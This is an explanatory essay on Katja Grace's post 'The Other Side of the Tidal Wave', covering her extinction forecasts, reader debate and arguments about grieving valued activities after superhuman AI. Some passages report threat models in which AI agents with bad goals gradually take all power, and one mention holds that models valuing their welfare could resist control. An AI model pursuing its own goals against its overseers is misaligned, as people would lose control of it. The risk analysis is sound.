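# Katja Grace's "The Other Side of the Tidal Wave": surviving advanced AI and losing the familiar world

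## What the post says and where it fits in Katja Grace's work

"The Other Side of the Tidal Wave" is a post of two short paragraphs by Katja Grace, who researches the future effects of artificial intelligence. She published it in November 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Grace guesses that AI has a 10–20% chance of causing human extinction in the coming decades. She feels worse about AI than this guess would suggest, because she finds it hard to imagine life staying on the rails even if humanity survives.

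Grace co-founded AI Impacts, which she describes in her website biography, *Katja Grace*, as a long-running project on questions that matter for AI forecasting and decisions about AI. She had earlier studied human ecology and science communication. Some essays from her personal blog, World Spirit Sock Puppet, also appear on the AI Impacts blog, including *We don't trade with ants* (2023). In TIME's *Katja Grace* (2024), a profile for the magazine's list of the hundred most influential people in AI, she describes herself as good at attending to things that might be important but are tempting to ignore, and the post is a fair example of this.

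Superhuman AI means AI that outperforms the best people at nearly all mental work. Extinction risk is the probability that AI causes the death of all humans. Aligned AI reliably acts on the goals and values that its makers, or people in general, want it to have. Grace's post is mostly about the survival case, meaning futures in which somebody builds superhuman AI and humanity survives. Survival does not imply full alignment, because people might live alongside an AI that is only roughly aligned, or one that has taken over most of their decisions.

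### The text and its premises

Nine things that Grace likes about the world appear in the post as likely to be over, or badly disrupted, once superhuman AI exists:

- writing
- explaining things to people
- friendships in which each person can be useful to the other
- pride in one's skills
- thinking
- learning
- working out how to get things done
- making things
- being able to tell easily what is conscious and what isn't

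The first eight of these are things people do, and most of them depend on a person's effort making some difference. The last is a convenience of living in a world where nearly everything that talks is a person. It would disappear once machines behaved like minds and nobody could tell whether they had any conscious experience.

Grace then says she doesn't trust that whatever replaces these things will be really good, or good for people, or that anyone could undo the change. The second paragraph, a single sentence, ends "it still feels like everything is coming to an end." The wave appears only in the title and presumably stands for the arrival of superhuman AI, with the survivors' world on its other side.

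Laid out as an argument, the post comes to this:

1. The extinction risk is 10–20%.
2. In the survival case, many activities that people value end or suffer badly.
3. There is no good reason to trust that the replacements will be good, or good for people.
4. The change may be irreversible.
5. So it makes sense to feel more distress than the extinction risk alone would call for.

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about the world, though Grace marks the first as a guess and softens the second with "seem likely". Premises 3 and 4 are adapted from her statement that she doesn't trust the replacements or the reversibility. There she is reporting a lack of confidence, which could be accurate even if the replacements turned out to be wonderful. A critic who describes one attractive future hasn't answered her; the critic would need a reason to expect that future over the others. In a reply under the post,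 Grace readily agreed that some of the possibilities are good.

Step 5 isn't in the post. Grace reports a feeling and tentatively offers a cause for it ("I think because"), but she doesn't say that the feeling is warranted or that her readers should share it. A reader can accept her whole account of where the distress comes from and still think the distress is a mistake. The reconstruction adds step 5 because most of the people who responded to her argued about it.

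The premises also depend on each other. Premise 2 alone describes a big change, which could be an improvement. Premise 3 makes that change a probable loss. Premise 4 determines how long the loss lasts, because if people could return to the old ways whenever the new ones disappointed them, a bad replacement would waste only a few years.

### How much the survival case could weigh

A small calculation, which is an illustration and not Grace's own, shows what the argument needs. Suppose somebody does build superhuman AI. Count extinction as a loss of 1, and call its probability p. Call the net share of value lost in the survival case s. The expected loss is then

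p + (1 − p)s.

Suppose p = 0.15, the middle of Grace's range, and s = 0.2, meaning that survivors end up with a world worth a fifth less than the present one. Extinction then contributes 0.15 to the expected loss, and survival contributes 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17. The total is 0.32, more than double the contribution from extinction alone. Survival contributes slightly more than extinction, even though it is the milder outcome, because it is much more likely.

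The survival case contributes more than extinction whenever s is greater than p/(1 − p). That threshold is about 0.18 at p = 0.15, and it ranges from about 0.11 at the bottom of Grace's range for p to 0.25 at the top. But Grace says only that her distress goes beyond what the extinction risk suggests, and any s above zero is enough for that, even if survival contributes less than extinction.

The conclusion therefore depends on the sign of s. If life after superhuman AI is a fifth better than life now, s is −0.2 and the survival case contributes −0.17. With the same extinction risk, the expected loss is then −0.02, a very slight gain, which reverses the conclusion. But s can be an average over different futures. If half the surviving worlds lose 60% of their value and the other half gain 20%, the average is still a loss of 0.2. So Grace can grant that many possible futures are good and keep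 her conclusion, provided the bad ones are bad enough.

The value of 1 also depends on whose losses are counted. If only people now alive count, losing most of the nine things on the list could easily be a fifth of what there is to lose. If all the generations that extinction would prevent count too, the total is far larger, and one generation's disorientation is a tiny part of it. In that case, s stays large only if the loss lasts as long as the future does, so the argument depends almost entirely on premise 4.

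### The surveys and the forecasting work

Grace is known mostly for work on p, or on when AI will reach some level of ability. AI Impacts ran surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The paper from the first survey was the 16th most discussed scientific paper of 2017, according to the *Media* list on her site. More than 2,700 researchers with recent papers in top AI venues answered the 2023 survey, whose results came out in January 2024. TIME reports that Grace's team asked them when AI would manage 39 tasks, and how worried they were about 11 bad scenarios over the next 30 years, such as authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations or AI making economic inequality worse. If science kept progressing smoothly, the respondents' estimates gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at almost every task by 2027.

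A majority of respondents also put at least a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. Of the nine news stories about the 2023 survey that Grace lists under *Media*, six have extinction in the headline. Her own estimate of 10–20% is higher than the 5% in most of those headlines. It is also narrower, because the respondents' figure includes outcomes that people might survive.

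Alongside the surveys, Grace has spent years examining the arguments about AI risk, usually looking for weak points. In 2021 she discussed weak points in the case for catastrophe, among other subjects, on episode 10 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. She published the fullest version of her critique in 2022 as "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). It looks for gaps in the standard argument, which is roughly that superhuman AI will have goals, that those goals will be bad by human standards, and that the future will therefore be bad. In "Let's think about slowing down AI", from the same year, she challenged the common assumption that nobody can slow the technology down, and pointed to other technologies that societies have held back despite their value.

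Grace gave her own estimate in *Will AI end everything?*, a talk at a 2023 effective altruism conference. She treats thinking as a resource, "cognitive labor", that AI will produce in enormous amounts, and she estimates how much of it will go towards bad futures and how much towards good ones. She calls her numbers made up. She guesses that about 28% of AI systems are agents, meaning systems that pursue goals of their own. Agents spend half their thinking on those goals and also control 20% of the thinking done by the other systems, which are tools. This gives agents 0.28 × 0.5 + 0.72 × 0.2, or about 28%, of all AI thinking to use for their own goals. She guesses that half of those goals are bad, so 14% of all AI thinking goes to bad ends.

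It is hard to tell from an average of 14% how often the bad side is ahead, so Grace also modelled the spread. In 27% of worlds, more thinking went to bad futures than to good ones. She lowered this to an 18% chance of disaster by this one route, because AIs with different bad goals would get in each other's way and because ownership matters as well as intelligence. Her overall estimate of doom was 19%, which she said she might change the next day.

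That 19% looks like the source of the post's "10–20%", but it measures something different. Grace opened the talk by separating two questions, whether AI will kill everyone and whether humans will lose the chance to shape the long-term future. She said she was mostly interested in the second, and her slide gives the topic as "Losing the future". A world where people are alive and comfortable while AI systems with bad goals decide everything that matters would count towards the 19%, but in the post it falls under the survival case. Anyone who takes p from the talk and then adds a loss for survivors will count some futures twice.

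A longer interview, in *AI Probability Trees*, breaks Grace's views down by outcome through a chain of estimates up to 2040. She gave a 50% chance to AI tools good enough to run a civil service department with a hundredth of the staff. Given such tools, she put 70% on AI agents controlling most AI resources, then 90% on the agents achieving their goals, and 50% on those goals being bad. She first said 25% for the last estimate, but raised it because the final answers looked too low to her. Multiplying these estimates, with a small deduction for policies that delay AI, gives a 15% chance of doom. The matching good branch, where the agents are capable and their goals aren't bad, gets 16%. The published probabilities add up to 112%, apparently because the branch for worlds saved by policy is listed as 12% when her inputs make it about 1.2%.

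These numbers weaken the calculation above somewhat. Half of the tree's probability lies in worlds where AI by 2040 is good but not superhuman, and in those worlds Grace's nine activities presumably carry on much as before. Worlds with very powerful AI and no doom get only about 35%. For survival to contribute as much as a 15% chance of extinction, the loss in that 35% would have to be about 0.43, much more than 0.18. The comparison is rough, because the tree stops at 2040, its "doom" is wider than extinction, and the post has no end date beyond "the coming decades". Still, survival contributes most to the expected loss for somebody who is fairly sure that superhuman AI is coming.

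In the interview, Grace also describes how life could go wrong without anyone dying or machines staging a coup. She says that, unless something happens very fast, there is maybe an 80% chance that AI agents much smarter than people take all the power in the long run. She can imagine this happening without anyone violating anyone's property rights, as competent agents get paid for their work and eventually make all the decisions. Competition may push people in this direction even if they dislike it. Her example is an AI system that manages a company's marketing. Everyone knows it is a bit dodgy and would rather it weren't, but a company that refuses to use it can't compete.

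Premise 3 needs a mechanism of this kind because elsewhere Grace is not very worried about whether AI can learn what people want. In the talk she disputes the idea that human values are so fragile that a small error ruins them. She points out that image models draw human faces better than she can, and that an AI might likewise learn her values more accurately than she could write them down. She also thinks she would quite like the long-run future that some other human picked. This can be reconciled with the post, because an AI could learn what Grace cares about and still not leave her with good replacements. The marketing example suggests one reason, which is that people can end up with something none of them wanted even when everyone's wishes are perfectly well understood. The other reason is that some of the nine goods depend on the AI not being there. For example, an AI that is better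 at everything would threaten a friend's enjoyment of being useful, even if it knew exactly how much the friend enjoyed it.

The post adds a look inside the good branch, which the forecasts don't examine. In the talk, "good futures" are whatever is left when the bad goals lose. In the tree, the interviewer gives the good branch a couple of lines, imagining anything from "some kind of human uplift" to a world where everyone lives as the richest people do now. Those categories help in asking whether AI will be a catastrophe, but not whether a person who likes explaining things would have anyone left to explain them to. Grace doesn't answer that in the post either, and she gives no estimate of s. She does point out that s may not be zero, and that she already seems to feel as if it were large.

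Grace does not appear to have written a sequel. She published little about AI in *world spirit sock stack*, the newsletter version of her blog, between the summer of 2024 and June 2025, and what she did publish was again about catastrophe. A piece from August 2024 lists ten arguments that AI is an existential risk, with polls on which are the most compelling. "Winning the power to lose", from that November, is the closest in mood to "The Other Side of the Tidal Wave". It compares people who win the fight to speed up AI to a dog that gets away from its owner and runs into the road.

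### Reception

The post drew 86 comments on LessWrong, a lot for something that takes under a minute to read. It also passed 100 karma, the site's tally of readers' votes, judging by a LessWrong bot's notice in the thread. The bot opens a prediction market on any post that reaches that score, according to *The LessWrong Team was selling dollars for 86 cents*. The market is on whether the post will finish in the top fifty of the site's annual review, and it starts at 14%.

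"The Other Side of the Tidal Wave" does not appear in the final ranking of LessWrong's review of 2023 posts. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, users wrote 6,264 posts that year, nominated 662 for the review and picked 50 for display. The ranking lists a little over 200 posts, including two others by Grace. Counting from zero, "We don't trade with ants" is at 40 and "A to Z of things" is at 136. Under the rules in *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, two positive votes were enough to get a post into the discussion phase, but it then needed at least one written review to reach the final vote. Grace's post may be absent only because nobody reviewed it.

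## Whether superhuman AI would spoil usefulness, skill and discovery

Premise 2 is that many activities people value would end or suffer badly in the survival case. Better machines would affect these activities differently. People still sing although recordings sound better, but a town with piped water has little use for a water carrier. The effect on each kind of item on Grace's list therefore depends on whether its value requires that no machine do it better. Being useful to others is most at risk. Pride in skill would mostly survive, except near the top of a field. People could still learn what is new to them, though they may lose the chance to discover something first. Telling what is conscious is a separate problem, and it has already become harder.

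### Being of use

One commenter on the post wrote that enjoying life depended on being useful, having political influence, competing for status and taking part in an economy of similar people. They couldn't see the appeal of the "good OpenAI ending", in which machines gradually take over every human skill, and considered it worse in many ways than a sudden death.

Someone asked how much of this was a wish to win zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is another's loss, and what the good ending would be for the losers. The question is fair for status and political influence, since not everybody can have more than their neighbours, but usefulness isn't zero-sum ("My laptop is useful and so am I"). The reply was that status games are more fun when the players agree on the terms, start roughly level and begin again from time to time, and that people can respect somebody who loses.

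That seems right, but a harder problem, raised in a further reply, is that usefulness depends on scarcity. A labourer's work is useful because it otherwise wouldn't get done, or would get done only by giving up something else. If a friendly AI does everything important, people have only unimportant things left to do.

Suppose your tax return would score 30 out of 100 for quality if you did it alone and 80 if a friend helped, so the friend's help adds 50 points. Now a free AI can do it to a score of 90. The friend knows as much about tax as before, but their help no longer adds anything. This happens because the AI is cheap and plentiful as well as better. If AI time were scarce and expensive, you might save it for something else and still ask the friend, for the same reason that a lawyer who types quickly may still employ a typist.

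Some kinds of usefulness depend on the particular person, as when an old friend visits someone in hospital. Several commenters expected people to go on wanting human company and advice, partly because people recognise themselves in one another. People could also be useful by keeping control of AI. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), the Princeton researcher Mark Braverman argues that society will still need mathematically trained people even if AI is the last invention anybody needs. Their job would change from building complex systems to keeping humans in charge of them. Overseers don't have to be better than the machine at everything, but the job is real only if their decisions still affect what happens, and Grace doubts that they will.

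A middle-aged commenter described the same problem in terms of motivation. Over this person's life, scarce things had kept becoming abundant, starting with sweets in childhood, and software skills that took much of their youth to learn had become obsolete. The commenter had adapted to abundance more than once. When the internet made interesting information abundant, for example, they turned to learning skills and creating things, but generative AI was now weakening their desire to do either.

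A user called ErickBall replied that the world has a great record of creating artificial scarcity, meaning limits that people impose on themselves so that effort still matters, such as the rules of a game. Games can even restore some usefulness. A goalkeeper is useful to ten teammates, although nobody needed the match to take place. But this works only among people who have agreed to play, and any of them could end the scarcity by leaving. ErickBall conceded that purpose "in the most profound sense" may be hard to create artificially, but doubted that most people feel much of it anyway. Games may be enough for people who don't, but the commenter who needed to be useful wanted to affect the rest of the world. Grace made a similar point when another user suggested that people could simply create personalised environments. She replied that this works if your preferences don't involve other people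 or the world.

### Pride in skill

A chess player commenting in the thread saw no reason why superhuman AI should devalue anything on the list. The commenter was a good player, but a grandmaster would win 90–95% of games between them. The grandmaster would lose a ten-game match to a player of world championship level by about 8.5 to 1.5, and that player would lose almost every game to Stockfish, a chess engine, running on a phone. Stockfish on a phone would lose most of its games to a stronger engine on a powerful desktop computer, and even that engine would probably lose to an opponent with unlimited retries. The commenter was very far from perfect chess and enjoyed the game more since engines arrived. An engine could show what each side had missed in a game against another person, and why the alternatives to a champion's moves didn't work. The commenter expected superhuman AI to provide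 tutoring of the same quality in every intellectual field.

The history of chess at least supports the claim that engines don't make people give up a game. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Chess.com passed 100 million members in December 2022. The Windows on Theory essay *Math after AI* (2026) describes chess as "actually thriving". The figures can't show that engines caused the growth, because the pandemic and a popular television series also brought in players. Many of the accounts are also presumably inactive.

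In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and three colleagues used a superhuman program to judge the quality of 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. Play improved after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best humans. Players also tried more new moves, and these were better than the new moves players had tried before. This is good evidence against the idea that people stop thinking once a machine surpasses them. But the study measured how well professionals played, and they might have played better while enjoying it less.

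Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, lost to AlphaGo by four games to one in 2016 and retired in 2019. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He later said that he could no longer enjoy the game.

Lee's case is compatible with the chess player's. Someone who already loses to thousands of people hardly notices one more stronger player, but Lee's aim was to be the best. Another commenter pointed out that most people have always known they would never be the best at anything, and many are happy anyway. If pride in skill generally works like this, superhuman AI would take it from only a small number of people.

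Unlike most work, though, games produce results that nobody needs, so players can ban engines and a win still means what it always did. Even so, such agreements have to be enforced. One commenter imagined people agreeing to live without AI enhancement while somebody secretly asked for 20 extra IQ points. In work, a ban harms whoever needs the result. A patient won't accept a worse diagnosis so that a doctor can take pride in reaching it unaided. Windows on Theory makes a similar distinction within mathematics. Recreational and competitive mathematics can set their own standards, but anyone who cares about the applications can't turn down discoveries because AI made them. So chess is good evidence about hobbies and sports, but weaker evidence about the pride a translator or an engineer takes in work that other people rely on.

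### Finding things out

Two commenters in the thread disagreed about whether a discovery is still new if the answer already exists. One cherished learning because it meant grappling with new territory, and felt that something would be "corrupted" if the answers already existed and technology could readily supply them. A user called dirk found this very strange, since almost everything a person can learn is already known to somebody. AI can't take away the novelty of what is new to you, dirk argued, because you have to experience a thing before it stops being novel.

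For ordinary learning, dirk is right. A student learning calculus for the first time loses nothing from Newton having discovered it in the seventeenth century. But dirk's reply doesn't cover people who try to find out what nobody knows. Their loss was still hypothetical in 2023, but it happened to mathematicians in autumn 2026.

On 6 October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results by its models, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. This is roughly the claim that, for certain puzzles, no efficient method can find even a poor solution when a nearly perfect one exists. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof since about 2009, and that after the release their nine-year-old son told her she had been "cooked".

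Aaronson guesses that Moshkovitz felt every emotion at once. She had always believed the conjecture, so the proof vindicated her, and everyone else who cared about solving crisply stated problems was now in the same position. Her messages that night were mostly about the mathematics. She complained that the paper read as if somebody on psychedelics had written it, and she had to ask an AI to piece its claims together. She thought mathematics might become "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI could check and carry out. She spent weeks working through the proof with colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture. Planet Musings (2026), a collection of physics and mathematics blogs, reports that by the end of October she probably understood the proof as well as anyone and had given two talks on it.

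In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls a dinner in November where somebody asked whether AI would need several more years to prove the hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He woke the next morning to news of the proof. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that days later, three researchers published an algorithm for a problem on which Moshkovitz had spent about two years. The algorithm's main ideas came from AI. Aaronson had written in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that if he ever proved another theorem, he expected it to be for enjoyment or edification, not because anyone needed him to.

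Other mathematicians described the loss more bluntly. Thompson (2026) reports in *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* that Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, said he had cried in the night and that OpenAI had "annihilated" his field. Steven Strogatz told Thompson about a letter in which Archimedes expected later discoverers to add to his theorems. Strogatz felt the letter was addressed to people like him. He feared losing a place in a shared search, which is more than the pleasure of novelty, and dirk's reply doesn't address that loss.

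In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of short statements, Henry Wilton described open problems as a resource that mathematicians had built up over decades or centuries, and objected to OpenAI using up so many at once. Only one person or machine can be the first to solve a given problem. Mathematicians can pose new problems, and Nicholas Williams pointed out in the same collection that making good conjectures has always been part of the job. He still found it sad, for people who like solving problems, that this ability no longer set mathematicians apart.

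Many of their colleagues were enthusiastic, some while sharing their concerns. *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, describes waking up every morning excited about the future of the field. Isabel Dahlgren, in *Blackboards, chessboards and AIs*, accepts that there may never be a "Dahlgren lemma" and looks forward to getting more answers. Roman Sauer was stunned to find one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two unrelated problems, and told Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians should radically expand their idea of what they do. AI has also helped newcomers contribute. Thompson mentions Shanmu Jin, a medical resident in China who used ChatGPT to solve a problem that professionals had failed to solve for decades.

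This testimony comes from people who chose to speak, and it mixes several kinds of loss. Some of the distress was about jobs. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes the mathematician Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI company, telling an angry audience in Berkeley that their profession might not exist when they graduated. Some of the distress was about OpenAI's conduct. A slower release and secure salaries would have helped with both concerns, but would not have given Duminil-Copin back his open problems.

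One response is that solving problems was never the real aim. Terence Tao argued in a talk at Caltech that it was only ever a proxy for human understanding, according to a post in Planet Musings. Critics call this moving the goalposts. Xena answers that experts have long known that theorems win prizes partly for the understanding they bring, and cites Peter Scholze's example of elliptic curves, a kind of equation that number theorists classify by "rank". The earlier record, a curve of rank 29, came with a geometric explanation, but the newer curves of rank 30 and 31 came with equations alone, and Scholze said that nobody had really learned anything from them.

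If the aim is understanding, AI would spoil much less of Grace's list. An AI can explain a proof to Moshkovitz, but it can't understand it for her. Her job of explaining the proof to everyone else is less secure, since it's needed partly because the original was so badly written. The physicist Matt Strassler, also in Planet Musings, isn't sure that experts will have anything to do in the long run besides interpreting AI's results. He also wants AI to become much better at writing papers, which would leave experts less interpreting to do.

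Caring about understanding doesn't always prevent the sadness, either. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis rates some definitions he wrote well above the theorem that made his name. He expected to feel vindicated and happy, but he was also worried and sad. And understanding takes years of effort, so people need a reason to pursue it. Xena mentions a doctoral student who was stuck on a lemma until ChatGPT solved it at the first attempt, and then wondered what the point of it all was. The student could still learn the proof, but the motive had weakened, as it had for the middle-aged commenter in 2023.

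### Knowing what is conscious

The last item on Grace's list doesn't depend on people outperforming machines, and people at the leading AI companies already disagree about it. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reported that Anthropic announced a ban on needless cruelty towards its models in October 2026, although it is highly uncertain whether they have any moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), he has also called protecting their welfare "very dangerous" because models that learn in training that their welfare matters would be very hard to control.

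## Whether it is reasonable to grieve over a change that may be for the better

Grace's distress could rest on any of three claims: that the future will be worse than the present, that forces outside people's control are imposing it on them, or that particular things she loves will end. Critics of the post mostly attacked the first claim, but the other two can be true even if it is false. Suppose a government floods a valley to make a reservoir and moves the villagers into better houses in a nearby town. Ten years later, nearly all of them say that their lives have improved. But nobody gave them a choice, and their village is gone. A villager can grieve for it without thinking that the old houses were better, or even that the government was wrong to build the reservoir.

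### A forced move

Ben Pace, who helps to run LessWrong, wrote under the post that he didn't share Grace's distress. If people survived and broadly kept their agency over the world, he was willing to take on the challenge of a new age. He wanted to know what sort of world she was imagining. Grace answered that she had little time to think about the possibilities. It bothered her that "very powerful processes beyond your control" would swap everything in your life for other things while you were busy trying not to die. She called this a red flag. She also thought people would be much less relaxed about a smaller change they could picture, such as a forced move to New York City.

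Pace agreed that the change would be jarring, and he could see why people would be upset about lost friendships. But with video calls and shared online workspaces, he wouldn't much mind moving to New York himself, and he might enjoy exploring it. If he were going to live for more than a trillion lifetimes, it would just be a new adventure.

The example leaves out a lot of what makes Grace's case hard. Somebody who hates New York can usually go home eventually, and home will still be there. Pace could video-call friends whose lives had stayed much the same, whereas superhuman AI would change his friends' lives along with his. He could also ask people who live in New York about it before he went. On the other hand, the example also leaves out the benefits that AI might bring, such as a cure for ageing.

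Grace's point about a red flag is partly about evidence. If nobody is steering a process towards what you want, you have little reason to expect that you will like the result. Pace's optimism depended on people keeping their agency, and another commenter guessed that Grace doesn't expect them to. If so, Grace and Pace disagree partly about what will happen. But people can also object to an imposed change that turns out well, as somebody might resent their parents for arranging even a happy marriage against their will. That is more a reason for resentment than for grief, which requires something to have ended.

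### The industrial revolution

One commenter sensed status quo bias in the post, which means preferring the present state just because it is the present state. The commenter argued that replacing "AI" with "industrial revolution" would hardly change the post's meaning, yet most people would rather live today than in the Middle Ages. The commenter also wasn't very impressed by the present, and hoped the future would solve factory farming, mental illness and ageing.

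People alive today are not the best judges of that bargain, because they got the benefits without living through the change. Somebody replied that the important question is what happens to people who don't adapt. Those who don't see the appeal of TikTok only miss some fun, but workers who ignored computers may be unable to find a job years before they retire. The same person also imagined peasants who felt safe because people would always need food, until somebody powerful built a factory on their fields and let them starve. This simplifies the history, since English landowners who enclosed common land mostly wanted it for farming. But the people who lost their livelihoods couldn't wait a century for living standards to rise.

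Economists have had much the same argument. Econlib's *Why should it be different this time?* (2017) responds to a column by Tyler Cowen, who thought that this time probably wouldn't be different and that people should worry for that reason. Cowen pointed to wages during the industrial revolution, among other problems of adjustment. Econlib replies that the revolution worked out pretty well because it permanently raised living standards. Both could be right, since the revolution was good for humanity in the long run but bad for a handloom weaver who was thirty in 1800.

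Another commenter suspected that somebody in every century had felt as Grace did about the next hundred years. Several people answered that this time is different. One argued that the world may have changed more between 1900 and 2000 than between 500 and 1500, and another that earlier machines replaced muscles while AI will replace brains. A sceptic pointed out that people said the same thing last time.

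The best reply was that earlier people were often right that many things they liked would soon be gone, and that this was sad, though not necessarily on balance. That argument doesn't depend on AI being special. Someone else posted the end of "Dover Beach", the Victorian poem in which Matthew Arnold hears religious faith going out like the tide. Arnold was right that faith was declining in Britain. Many people now think the country is better for it, but that doesn't mean he was wrong to miss that faith.

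### The reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to detect status quo bias. It discusses technologies that would make people more intelligent, but the method is general. If someone thinks that raising some quantity would have bad consequences overall, and that lowering it would too, they are claiming that the present level is better than the levels on either side of it. Few levels are like that, so they need to explain why this one is. If they can't, there is reason to suspect bias.

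Take one thing behind Grace's list, which is how much people need each other's help:

1. Superhuman AI would reduce this need, perhaps almost to zero, and Grace expects the result to be bad.
2. Now imagine the need rising. Without search engines or washing machines, people would depend on their friends and neighbours far more.
3. Anyone who would welcome that passes the test, because they think people already need each other too little.
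4. Anyone who wouldn't welcome it has to explain why people in 2023 happened to need each other about the right amount.

Bostrom and Ord accept that people can sometimes justify preferring the status quo. One possible reason is the burden of the transition, which might make the United States right to keep its old units of measurement even though the metric system is better. They reply that such burdens come only once, while the benefits are permanent. That is reassuring about humanity, but less so for someone in middle age, who bears the whole burden and may enjoy only a few decades of the benefits unless AI also extends their life.

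Another possible explanation is risk. Here Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen poetry, music or humour. This is a good reply to Grace's difficulty in imagining how life could stay on the rails, since failing to imagine what will replace familiar things is weak evidence either way about whether the replacements will be good. However, the tribe got to debate the change, and people facing advanced AI may not.

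A more serious limit, which Bostrom and Ord note in a footnote, is that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely to include the best one. Grace could think that people in 2023 needed each other slightly too much and still think that a world where nobody needed anybody would be awful. Clarke (2016) argues more generally that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise.

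They also offer a "double" version, which takes transition costs and risk into account. In it, a chemical in the water supply damages everyone's brain, and a permanent gene therapy makes up the difference. When the chemical disappears years later, nobody would want to put it back to keep intelligence at its old level. In an AI version, a disease might impair half the world's doctors, and hospitals might install AI systems that exactly cover the shortfall. Once the doctors recovered, hardly anyone would switch the systems off to restore the previous standard of care, so the extra medical help must have been worth having even without the disease.

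This is convincing for AI as a tool in hospitals. The same example is much harder to construct for superhuman AI, because any disaster that such AI merely offset would leave little of the status quo to preserve.

Both versions test judgements about whether a change has good consequences overall. Bostrom and Ord treat attachment differently. They describe an experiment in which students received a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could then swap. About 90% kept what they had, although random assignment should have given half of them the item they liked less. But the students may have become attached to their mugs, and Bostrom and Ord accept that such attachment may not be irrational.

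### Keeping things that already exist

G. A. Cohen, a left-wing political philosopher, defended a version of this attitude. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) describes a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable even when something more valuable could replace it. Grace's post cites neither Cohen nor Bostrom and Ord, but Cohen's argument fits her feeling that everything is coming to an end better than most of what her defenders wrote in the thread.

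*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates Cohen's view with several examples. Suppose Michelangelo had made his *David* from a unique material, and could destroy it to make an even more beautiful *Eve* from the same material. On Cohen's view we should keep *David*, because anyone who would make the swap values the statue only for the amount of beauty in it, and not as the particular thing it is. People also value things because of their own relation to them. A bride keeps her wedding dress even if she could replace it with a more beautiful one, and a family doesn't put down an arthritic old dog to make room for a livelier puppy.

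Other considerations can outweigh this bias. If the dog is blind, deaf and in pain, the family may be right to put it down, but they should still mourn it. So Cohen's view may not change a decision, but it can still make grief the right response to it. Someone could believe that superhuman AI was worth building and also be right to grieve over what it ended.

Not everyone accepts that the bias is justified. The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2008) agrees that we wouldn't wish for a world where we had better relationships with completely different people, but concludes that love distorts our preferences in ways that are fortunate, even if they aren't strictly rational. Our attachment to *David* may also come from its history. Pugh and colleagues imagine that Michelangelo has just finished *Eve* and wants to destroy it to make something better. The case for letting him is much stronger than it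 would be for *David*, even though both statues exist. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that people who judge actions purely by their results can count historical significance as part of a thing's value, so they could say that *David* was simply worth more than *Eve*.

Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that we have reason to keep things because breaking an attachment is painful. If the pain were all that mattered, superhuman AI might be able to solve the problem by removing it. One commenter on Grace's post asked why people in a utopia wouldn't just change themselves to fully enjoy the new world. Cohen would presumably answer that this would end the mourner's grief without bringing back anything that was lost.

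Cohen's argument applies more easily to particular things, such as *David*, a friendship, or the shared search that Strogatz feared losing his place in, than to the kinds of activity on Grace's list, such as writing and learning. Cohen himself extended it to humanity, though. He would not have wanted genetic technology to remove all our bad features, partly because they belong to the package that makes human beings the particular creatures we cherish. If humanity counts as a particular thing, perhaps a way of life in which people need each other does too. But life in a medieval village would also count, and most people are glad that it ended.

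### Ageing and pessimism

Two people in the thread tried to explain the mood behind the post. One wondered whether Grace was mistaking an ordinary part of getting older for a catastrophe, because much of what people learn to value when young later stops being widely valued. This is probably partly right. The middle-aged commenter whose software skills had become obsolete described a similar experience, but found rapid technological change more disorienting than growing up. Ageing also can't fully explain the mood if people feel the same way before they have even started a family. And a feeling that tends to come with age can still be about a real loss.

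The other was wary of people in AI alignment becoming pessimistic by temperament in a way that affects their judgement, and called the post a fairly central example. This is a fair worry about the field, since people who expect AI to go well have less reason to work on making it safe. But Grace is an odd example, because she had spent years looking for holes in the case for catastrophe, and the post keeps her estimate separate from her feelings. If her mood were driving her forecasts, you might expect her estimate to be higher.

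Grace doubled an estimate in the probability-tree interview because the final answers looked too low, and this counts against her. She may have been sensibly checking the answers against everything else she believed, or her mood may have influenced her.

### Mourning a life without AI

Nikola Jurkovic, who works on AI safety, gives a purer example of grief over a change for the better. His November 2025 essay "Mourning a life without AI" begins with him looking at his only pair of winter boots and thinking he will probably never buy another. He thinks it more likely than not that AI will kill everyone within 20 years. He also sees some chance of a utopia in which people live for billions of years. Even a 15% chance of a billion years comes to 150 million years, so he expects AI to improve his life on average. But he would be very scared to press a button that had a 15% chance of taking him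 to that utopia and a 60% chance of killing him.

Jurkovic had hoped to raise a family in a world similar to this one. He expects that, if humanity survives, people will be able to live out almost any fantasy in a simulation. But he doesn't want a simulated family, because either the children would be zombies with no feelings, or they would have feelings and he would consider it a crime to make them live in a world worse than the one outside.

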